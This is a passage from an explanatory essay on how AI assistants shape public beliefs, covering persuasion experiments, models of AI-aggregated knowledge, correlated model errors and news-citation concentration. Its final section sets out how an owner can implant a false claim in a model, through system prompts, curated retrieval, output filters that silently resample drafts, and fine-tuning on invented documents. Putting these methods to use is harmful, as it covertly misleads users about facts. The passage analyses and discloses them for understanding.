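It is less safe to assume that a person's sources are independent of one another. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. A slanted reply to either kind of question could change how someone judges what they read in a newspaper. Attention share does not capture this effect, so it probably understates how much an assistant's owner could influence beliefs. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% of respondents,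 fewer than half of those users, said that they always or often clicked through to the original source, and people may exaggerate how often they check. Chatbot users who do click through are more likely than search engine users to be verifying what they have read.

The survey also covers only part of what people ask. It counted standalone chatbots, so it left out the AI overviews in Google's search results, which Google restricts for breaking news but shows for many background questions about the same events. The survey also covered only news, which excludes history, medicine, law and most other subjects on which people consult an assistant. Anyone who follows politics hears from several outlets without trying, but someone who looks up the health minister may ask only one assistant. That assistant then has all of the person's attention for that question, which surveys of weekly news habits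 do not measure.

A false belief about a fact can also do harm without being held by a majority. The measure of harm here is simpler than Prat's index. A false answer misleads about ν × a of the people who look the matter up, where a is the share who consult only the assistant that gives it and ν is the share of those who are naive. Suppose 40% of people ask the same assistant and consult nothing else, and half of those are naive. One in five then comes away with the wrong name for the minister. Chatbots' small share of news consumption is therefore reassuring about elections today, but it is weak evidence about their influence on facts that people look up once.

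### Experiments with slanted text

Experiments can show how readily people take up a slant in AI-written text. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this with autocomplete, the feature that offers to finish a sentence as someone types. Their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail.

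In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote without help. Another used an autocomplete tool, built on GPT-3.5, that the researchers had set to favour testing. As participants typed, the tool offered phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept or ignore. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. The researchers then asked for everyone's views on testing, mixing in questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the tool were almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of tool users who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

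The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, to track how each person's view changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who wrote with the suggestions again moved towards the model's, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change.

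Warning participants that the tool was biased did not reduce the shift, though the researchers had expected it to. Some participants were told beforehand and others straight afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Most participants denied that the tool had influenced them. About three-quarters thought its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

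Half a point is a large effect for a few minutes of writing, but it can't be converted directly into Prat's naive fraction. An average of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved by one point, or that an eighth of them moved from one end of the scale to the other. The outcome of a vote depends on how many people cross the middle. Naaman told Science News that changing an election's outcome can take just "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is fair for close elections, but the experiments measured opinions on issues, not how people voted. They also required everyone to write an argument, which may have contributed to the effect. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may adjust their views to match what they have just written.

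Asking a chatbot about history is closer to everyday use. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) examines how reading a model's summary of an event affects people's opinions. According to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers gave 1,912 Americans short texts on the Seattle general strike of 1919 and on 1968 student protests that demanded more attention to ethnic minorities in universities. Some read the Wikipedia entries. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to either a neutral prompt or one asking for a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

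Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who read the neutrally requested summaries averaged 3.57. The average would differ by the same amount if one reader in ten moved by one point. Summaries with a liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant mainly moved people who were already conservative.

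Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, called the effects modest and was a little surprised to find any. His team had picked events that few people know about, and he expected that a summary of the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have had no effect. The result may therefore not apply to famous events, but obscure subjects are the ones people need to look up and have no other account of. The summaries were accurate, so fact-checking would not have prevented their influence. In Prat's model, too, the biased owner never invents a story and gains power entirely by choosing which true stories to report.

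### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can also answer objections. Much of the recent debate about this draws on persuasion studies published in 2025 by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) summarizes the wider literature as showing that models can reduce belief in conspiracy theories and bring people closer to expert opinion, but can also spread useful falsehoods and change how people intend to vote. The paper's February 2026 preprint cites Lin and colleagues for the effects on voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues for the finding that newer models, which reason at length before replying, persuade only slightly better than older ones. Earlier work had attributed the persuasion mainly to the messages themselves, because a model can tailor its replies to one person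 and supply a lot of information quickly.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether the model's reputation also matters. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the original pool, 93% qualified. Each participant had a three-round conversation about one such belief with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and to remain truthful.

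Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another group read that AI models have biases that their developers try to correct, but was not told which way those biases lean. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

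Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning thus reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% abandoned it completely without a warning and 22.1% after the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general statement about bias did. People who received the stronger warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing harder.

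Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so some of the 1.20 points may reflect people answering differently the second time. The researchers had selected people who agreed with a statement, and in any such group a few will agree less when asked again. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the model's real effect. Even then, a large part of the effect probably remained. People who had just read that the model favoured their opponents still moved a long way towards its position, which fits poorly with Prat's division of voters into naive ones and sophisticated ones who are immune to slant.

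They were not necessarily gullible, since GPT-4.1 gave them sound arguments, at least by the standards of academic economics, and people can accept a good argument from a speaker they distrust. A model that argued for a false claim might lose more of its influence once users became suspicious. This experiment can't show whether it would, because the model was instructed to tell the truth.

### From the laboratory to the public

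All three teams measured opinions shortly after a single exposure. Williams-Ceci's team did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. Karell thinks small effects could add up over many questions, but nobody has shown yet that they do. The effect of one answer might also fade by the next morning, or a hundred slanted answers might shift opinions little more than the first. Estimates of how much an assistant's owner influences someone who consults it every day vary greatly depending on which of these is true.

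The participants also had only one source at a time. Outside the laboratory, a person who reads a slanted account of a strike may hear the other side from a colleague or a news bulletin, and Kennedy and Prat expect competing coverage to offset much of any one outlet's bias. Effects in ordinary life can be much smaller. The Fox News study covered up to four years of a partisan channel's presence, in places where people had plenty of other news, and found a change of less than one percentage point in the vote. However, that figure averages over everyone in those places, including the many who never watched. A review cited by Kennedy and Prat found that 6% to 20% of people exposed to a message were persuaded. Those rates come from older forms of political persuasion, not from AI, but they suggest that Prat's 8.5% is a reasonable starting figure.

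People who rely on a single assistant get little help from rival sources unless they first suspect something.

### Why the bias has to be noticed

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the researchers made people suspicious by telling them that the model was biased and which party it favoured, and this reduced persuasion. Participants in Williams-Ceci's first experiment got no such warning, and most saw nothing wrong with suggestions that the researchers had deliberately slanted. When a model's owner quietly slants it, users must either notice the slant themselves or hear about it from someone who has.

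A warning also has to be one that people can act on. Some of the participants who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool knew about the bias, and their views still shifted. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people sorted items into categories with advice from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. Warnings worked better there, and generally led people to copy fewer of the mistakes. In the third experiment, though, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them, and the warning helped only later, when they made decisions alone. Unlike an essay on the death penalty, a sorting task has right answers that a wary person can look for, which may be why the same kind of warning did so little for the essay writers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's conversations, people who learned that the model favoured the other party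 had something specific to argue against, and they could argue with the model directly.

A slant towards a user's own side is less likely to set off that reaction. Shu and colleagues' conservative summaries mainly affected conservatives, who had little reason to object to them. An owner could therefore strengthen one group's views without many complaints from that group, although outsiders might still object.

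Accusations of bias can make an assistant less persuasive even when they are false. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned towards Republican sources and told Republicans that it leaned towards Democratic ones, and the warnings reduced persuasion in both groups. Participants became less willing to give up beliefs that economists consider mistaken. A politician who dislikes an accurate answer can make the same kind of accusation, and if every assistant is constantly accused of bias, justified accusations will be harder to recognise.

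People who recognise a bias can switch to another source. Prat cites research by Ruben Durante and Brian Knight on Italy, where state television changed its coverage after Silvio Berlusconi came to power and a minority of viewers moved to other channels. Those viewers could see the change, and everyone watching the same channel saw the same broadcast. But the user of an assistant sees only their own conversations and, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, has little way of learning how often the company changes the assistant's settings.

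## What reliance on one model does to knowledge when nobody intends harm

A company that never slants its model can still distort what people believe. Developers train models largely on what people write, people draw on the models' answers when they write more, and developers train the next version on that writing. A view that had too much weight in the first round of training can gain more in later rounds. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this loop mathematically and gives conditions under which the AI brings people closer to the truth or takes them further from it.

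### A loop between people and a model

The model builds on a standard account of how opinions spread, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person's belief is a number, which they replace in every round with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. Suppose people want to know how many months a health minister's reform has cut from hospital waiting times. Each starts with one piece of evidence, perhaps from a recent hospital visit, and gets no more. All the evidence is equally reliable, so the efficient answer is the unweighted average.

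Acemoglu and colleagues then add an aggregator, an AI system that pools people's beliefs and feeds one answer back to them. Person i's belief p now changes according to

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

Here a(t) is the aggregator's answer in round t, Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and βᵢ is person i's reliance on the AI, between 0 and 1. The aggregator's answer changes too:

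a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the training data, and people who post a lot online would have large weights. The persistence ρ is the fraction of its previous answer that the aggregator keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Under mild conditions everyone, including the aggregator, ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the efficient answer.

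### Two groups and one aggregator

Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority whose evidence points to a cut of one month, and one-third to a minority whose evidence points to no cut. The efficient answer is 0.667 months. People are five times as likely to be connected to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other, a tendency called homophily. Majority members therefore give 10/11 of their attention to their own group. Minority members give only 5/7 of their attention to their own group, because the majority is twice as large.

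Without AI, the majority's influence on the consensus, s, satisfies s × 1/11 = (1 − s) × 2/7, which gives s = 22/29. The majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, so the consensus is also 22/29, or about 0.759. People overestimate the reform because the minority hears much more from the majority than the majority hears from the minority.

Now give everyone a reliance of 0.5, set the persistence to 0.1, and let the majority supply 90% of the training weight. The paper's formula for the consensus then comes down to a weighted average of three numbers. They are the aggregator's first answer (0.9), the majority's belief after one round of talk (10/11, or 0.909) and the minority's (2/7, or 0.286):

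0.357 × 0.900 + 0.554 × 0.909 + 0.089 × 0.286 = 0.850

The learning gap has doubled, from 0.092 to 0.184. If the training weights match the population instead, the first answer is 0.667 and the same calculation gives

0.357 × 0.667 + 0.445 × 0.909 + 0.198 × 0.286 = 0.699

That gap is about a third of the gap without AI, so a well-balanced aggregator helps. With these settings, it helps when the majority's training weight is between about 47% and 76%.

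When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight makes learning worse at every level of segregation, and the harm grows with segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when reliance is low, giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very divided one the groups hear too little from each other to correct the AI.

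### How quickly the aggregator updates

A developer could aim for the helpful range if it knew how segregated society was and how much each group relied on its model, but it will rarely know either precisely. Suppose it matches the training weights to the population, but the majority barely uses the AI (reliance 0.05) while the minority depends on it heavily (0.9). The formula then gives these results:

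| Training weight on majority | Reliance (majority, minority) | Persistence | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 90% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.184 |
| 67% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.699 | 0.032 |
| 67% | 0.05, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.797 | 0.130 |
| 67% | 0.05, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.724 | 0.057 |

In the fourth row, balanced training data produce a worse result than having no AI. The minority quickly replaces its own view with the aggregator's output, and a fast aggregator then retrains on a population that has lost almost all of the minority's evidence. The slow aggregator in the last row retains much of what it learned at the start.

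The paper's main theorem generalises this contrast. When persistence is above a threshold, ρ*, some range of training weights improves learning for every pattern of reliance and every level of homophily within a wide band. (For a majority twice the minority's size, the band must start above 4 and extend beyond 40.) No such range exists below ρ*, where the aggregator updates quickly.

This is a demanding test, and an aggregator that fails it may still do good in most societies. Slow updating also does better in the theorem partly because no new evidence arrives after the start, so an old answer never goes out of date. A real model that updated slowly would keep giving the previous health minister's name after a new one took office. The danger in the theorem comes from retraining on text that the model has already influenced, and it would not apply in the same way to a developer that frequently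 added fresh reporting.

### One model for every subject

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, such as local newspapers or specialised AI models. In this comparison there are two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. Each local aggregator trains on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. These local aggregators bring people closer to the truth on both topics than having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

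A global aggregator uses the same training weights for every topic, so weights that favour the majority help on the topic the majority knows and hurt on the minority's topic. In the two-group example, let the right answer on each topic be 1. A global aggregator with population weights leads people to 0.699 on the majority's topic and 0.301 on the minority's. If people instead give their own group's local aggregator a reliance of 0.5 and the other group's 0.4, they reach 0.912 on the majority's topic and 0.716 on the minority's.

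Part of that difference comes from a simplification. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and the global aggregator averages those zeros in as if they were informed opinions. A developer that could tell ignorance from an informed belief of zero would lose less. Real developers can also weight sources differently by subject, for instance by trusting medical journals more on medicine. The theorem applies to a model to the extent that its developer does not do this, or does it badly.

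### An answer that never changes

A persistence of exactly 1 describes an aggregator that has stopped learning from anyone, such as a model whose company no longer updates it. The paper's theorems exclude this case, but its equation for beliefs still covers it. Suppose the aggregator always gives the answer c and everyone's reliance is β. Each person's weights on other people sum to 1, so subtracting c from both sides leaves

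pᵢ(t+1) − c = (1 − β) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ (pⱼ(t) − c)

The right-hand side averages people's distances from c and multiplies the result by 1 − β. Each round therefore shrinks the largest distance to at most 1 − β times its previous value, and all beliefs converge to c, whatever evidence people began with. If reliance is only 0.05, the largest distance halves within about 14 rounds, since 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. A little trust in the model is enough because people also listen to each other, and everyone they listen to is moving toward c.

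Fresh evidence from outside weakens this result considerably. Suppose people also give a weight γ in every round to new evidence that points to the true value x. Beliefs then settle at

(βc + γx) / (β + γ)

With β and γ both at 0.05, people's beliefs end up halfway between the model's answer and the truth. If γ is 0.2 and β stays at 0.05, their beliefs keep only a fifth of the model's error. Patients keep finding out how long they wait for treatment, and their experience would steadily correct beliefs based on a wrong figure for waiting times. A wrong account of a strike in 1919 would go mostly uncorrected, because hardly anyone comes across new evidence about it.

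### Whether rival models are separate sources

These results all assume one aggregator, while the market of 2026 has several. People who use different assistants can correct each other if the models make different mistakes, but if the mistakes are the same, the public is in much the same position as if it had only one model. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many people or institutions rely on the same or very similar models, so that their errors coincide.

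*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second opinion from another company's model may therefore become less independent.

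Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unqualified, in which case their low rankings were correct.

The same difficulty affects the leaderboard results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any estimate of monoculture depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) If two independent models each answer 70% of questions correctly and every question is equally hard, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 58% of them. But if half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model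 gets 40% of the rest, the two will match on about 76%, even though they are still independent on the harder questions.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in this way, the excess agreement on both leaderboards shrank dramatically, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But their second experiment suggests that the method can hide real agreement. It infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared, and it returned as the team added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the leaderboard models are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity.

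In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether pairs of models agreed more than tempting wrong answers would explain. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average, the pairs showed some excess agreement. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most as among the most similar pairs. They measured difference by how poorly a compression program could shorten the two models' texts together. The estimate doesn't fully account for hard questions, so shared difficulty could still explain some of the excess.

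Checking a fact with a second assistant doesn't help the user if both give the same wrong answer, whether because they learned from the same web pages or because the question is hard. The remedy depends on the cause, since more varied training would help with shared pages, while a hard question may need a person who knows the subject.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models carry about as much independent information as 1.2 uncorrelated ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18). Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. The choice of baseline matters here too, because an event that surprises everyone pushes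 all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and Spiro found no significant influence after allowing for that. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long and none of the three models existed. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. The finding is some reassurance about experts in ChatGPT's first months, but it is weak evidence about the general public since then.

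### Which news outlets assistants cite

When an assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it reads. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI overviews and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news outlet. Gemini didn't use the BBC either, while Google's overviews used it in 52.5% of answers. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reported that the leading outlet on each tool received, on average, 34% of that tool's links to news organisations.

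This pattern can arise without anyone planning it. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, and ChatGPT appears to comply, which keeps the UK's most popular news outlet out of its most widely used assistant. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which may help explain why ChatGPT uses it so often. Each decision is reasonable for the organisation that made it. However, IPPR's experiment was small. Another AI model wrote the queries, Google produced overviews for only 61 of them, and the tools' choice of sources can change quickly.

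In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen used IPPR's figures to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each tool. All four were far more concentrated than any route to online news that he and Richard Fletcher had measured in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and going directly to a news site. Nielsen warns that the comparison is inexact because most of the 2017 data came from tracking what people read, while the AI data came from test queries. His calculation also covers only the top ten outlets for each tool, but the high scores don't depend on the smaller outlets. The BBC's 41% of news links in Google's overviews adds 1,681 points to the index by itself.

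A much larger study, Carragher's *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), supports the general finding. It compared the outlets that seven AI systems cite with the outlets that people visit, using ownership and traffic data for 77 countries. Citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the system. The increase was largest in countries where many outlets now share the audience, which have the most variety to lose. The systems also tended to favour a country's state-controlled media when asked in that country's language. Carragher counted citations but did not follow traffic over time, so the study does not show that readers' attention has shifted.

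Different assistants favour different outlets, which offsets some of the concentration. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from conversations between real users and 12 models. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the Times of India's website, and Perplexity's cited the BBC. On a scale where 1 means identical citation habits, pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Consulting a second company's assistant therefore adds new sources more reliably than it adds different errors and strengths. If one assistant took the whole market, the public would rely on the outlets it favours, and any outlet it could not or would not use would lose most of the readers it reaches through assistants.

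### Who would keep general knowledge up to date

AI assistants depend on people to keep finding things out and publishing them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, modelled what might happen if AI weakened people's reasons for doing so. The result would be the same if people divided their questions evenly among ten assistants, so it does not require a dominant company.

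In this model, good decisions take both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case gets the benefit of treating that patient well. The work also adds slightly to what all doctors know, but the doctor gains nothing from that. An AI system that gives good advice on the case reduces the reward for working it out, so doctors make less effort and the contribution to general knowledge shrinks too. Meanwhile, the world changes and old knowledge loses its value. The stock of general knowledge, X, develops as

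next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λIe))

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Effort rises with X, because a doctor who understands the disease gets more out of studying the patient. It falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this as an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When X is close to zero, the amount of knowledge lost in each round is proportional to X², and effort is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If X halves, the loss falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, so it more than replaces what is lost and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6,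 effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is 4, a steep response in which a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge without destroying it. Above it, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough and the AI's accuracy stays below a certain level. Beyond that level, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. People's overall welfare is therefore highest when the AI's accuracy is limited. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cap accuracy by adding noise to the AI's advice, after first withholding the advice entirely if knowledge needs rebuilding.

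They also find that pooling human knowledge more widely always helps, which seems to conflict with the case for local aggregators. But their model pools unbiased, correctly weighted evidence, while the global aggregator in the other model pools beliefs that people have already taken from each other and from the aggregator itself.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the collapse result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They expect this elasticity to vary widely, since doctors and engineers have licences, liability and reputations that keep them learning whatever the AI can do. They also doubt that any company would agree to make its product less accurate, and note that people have feared for human knowledge since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory.

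Their strongest objection is to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are a clear counterexample, and AI systems now prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that produces general knowledge. In that case, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. They assume, however, that the AI's discoveries stay fixed as its advice improves. If better models also discover more, as Kallel and El Louadi suppose, general knowledge could grow as AI improves. This is most plausible in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. But a model cannot work out from its existing data how long patients waited last month, so somebody has to collect the figures.

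The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats, which the public can't see but the AI companies that store them might.

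In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the model's assumption that everyone is alike and produces general knowledge only by accident. Real societies have people whose main work is to maintain that knowledge and pass it on, a role Robbins compares to that of grandmothers in human evolution. These people's effort does not depend on the reward that AI takes away, and adding even a few of them to the equations prevents knowledge from falling to zero.

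Assistants draw on what teachers, reference editors and reporters publish, and many of these people need an income from readers. IPPR reports that people are roughly half as likely to click on news links when Google shows an AI overview, and that publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic within three years. An assistant that answers questions well from published work can therefore reduce the number of people who produce it.

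## How an owner can change what a model says

The distortions described so far can occur without anyone intending them. An owner who wants a different answer can intervene at seven points between the training data and the user's screen. Suppose an owner wants its assistant to tell people that the health minister's reform cut hospital waiting times by six months, when it cut them by one month. The table lists the interventions from shallowest to deepest. The times are rough estimates for the engineering work and exclude testing.

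| Point of intervention | What changes | Time needed | Reach | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions before every conversation | Minutes | One application | A leaked copy, or answers that collapse when a user argues |
| Retrieved sources | Which pages the model receives, and in what order | Minutes to days | Questions that trigger a search | Citations that omit obvious sources |
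| Output filter | Which replies reach the user | Minutes to days | Replies on the chosen subject | Refusals, or replies that stop midway |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | Weights, through sample answers or ratings | Hours to days | Every product that uses the new weights | Related questions that still get the old answer |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents | Weights, through thousands of invented texts | Hours to days | The same products, including tasks that only touch on the claim | A model that brings up the claim unprompted |
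| Direct editing | A few weight matrices, by formula | Seconds per fact, after some preparation | One fact, and sometimes its neighbours | Follow-up answers that contradict the new fact |
| Pretraining data | The text from which the model first learns | Months | Everything built on that model | Gaps that other companies' models do not have |

The owner can reverse changes to the prompt, the sources or the filter within minutes, because they don't affect the model's weights. The other four methods change the weights, so the new answer appears in every product that runs on the model.

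### Prompts, sources and filters

The simplest method is to add a sentence about waiting times to the system prompt. This works fairly well until a user pushes back. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested prompting and two deeper methods on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers had another model write 20 system prompts asserting the claim as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one. Llama then applied the wrong temperature even in tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often dropped the claim when a second model argued against it over four turns, or when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles.

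Telling a model to lean left or right can have little effect on its answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, using system prompts that assigned them a left-wing or a right-wing position. Most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave nearly the same answers under both prompts, and spelling out positions on nine topics made little difference. The answers of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the very small Gemma 2 changed much more. Placing four political questions with sample answers in the user's message shifted answers more than the system prompts did, especially on economic questions and with larger, newer models. An operator can do this too, because its software assembles the whole prompt.

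A yes-or-no question shows slant only if it is strong enough to change the answer. Shu and colleagues got accurate but slanted histories from GPT-4o just by asking for them. A prompt that fails to change a "no" into a "yes" can still produce a flattering summary, perhaps because a model can shift its emphasis without contradicting anything in its training data.

The owner can also choose which pages the model reads. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, stored new facts as text outside the model and used software to insert the relevant one into each prompt. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 then gave the new answer to 90% of questions, and to 90% when the questions were reworded. The best method that changed the model's weights reached 46% and 35%. Inserting text also left the model's answers to unrelated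 questions unchanged. An owner who controls the search tool may therefore not need to alter the model.

Real searches return pages that disagree. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) built a stress test in which every search returned one correct document, one out-of-date document and one written to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, got only 59.2% of the answers right. An owner who moved the correct page further down the list, or left it out, would presumably lower the model's accuracy further. If the page were left out, the user would still see citations to real pages and have no direct sign that one was missing.

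An output filter can block an accurate account of the reform, though it can't write a new one. A refusal is easy to notice, so a careful owner might have the software discard an unwelcome draft and generate another from the model. If seven drafts in ten mentioned the true figure, the software would need a little over three attempts on average to get one that didn't (1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3). The user would wait slightly longer and read a fluent reply that left out how small the improvement was. This method works only for omissions, and only while the model still produces some drafts the owner finds acceptable.

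### Training on preferred answers

Fine-tuning puts the claim into the model's weights, so the model repeats it without being instructed to. The owner collects many questions about waiting times, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model until it produces those answers. The owner can also get this result by training the model on ratings of its replies.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested the question-and-answer version on changes much like a new health minister. They gave companies new chief executives and governments new officials, all invented people the model could not have known about. After training, Qwen3-32B named the new person every time, however the question was worded. When it had to use the new fact to work out something else, such as the slogan of the company a particular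 person runs, it answered correctly 86.5% of the time.

The same training did more damage on a second set of facts, where many of the changes were implausible, and the model answered only 52.7% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly. Gao and colleagues got 83.3% with a method that teaches the new fact in context. They write a short background story about the change, then have the model generate questions that combine the new fact with information already in its training. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and another copy is trained to give the same answers, usually without the story. On the realistic changes, this method raised the score on multi-step questions to 93.8%.

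Gao and colleagues meant their method to keep models up to date, and it would do that well, but it would work equally well for an owner whose background story was false.

### Training on invented documents

Synthetic-document fine-tuning uses the same idea on a larger scale. The owner writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For the waiting-time claim, these might cover how hospitals reorganised their surgery, what the minister told parliament and how much money the shorter queues saved. A language model expands this description into thousands of invented news stories, textbook chapters and academic papers, then criticises and revises them. The owner then trains the target model on these documents in the same way that the model was originally trained on web text.

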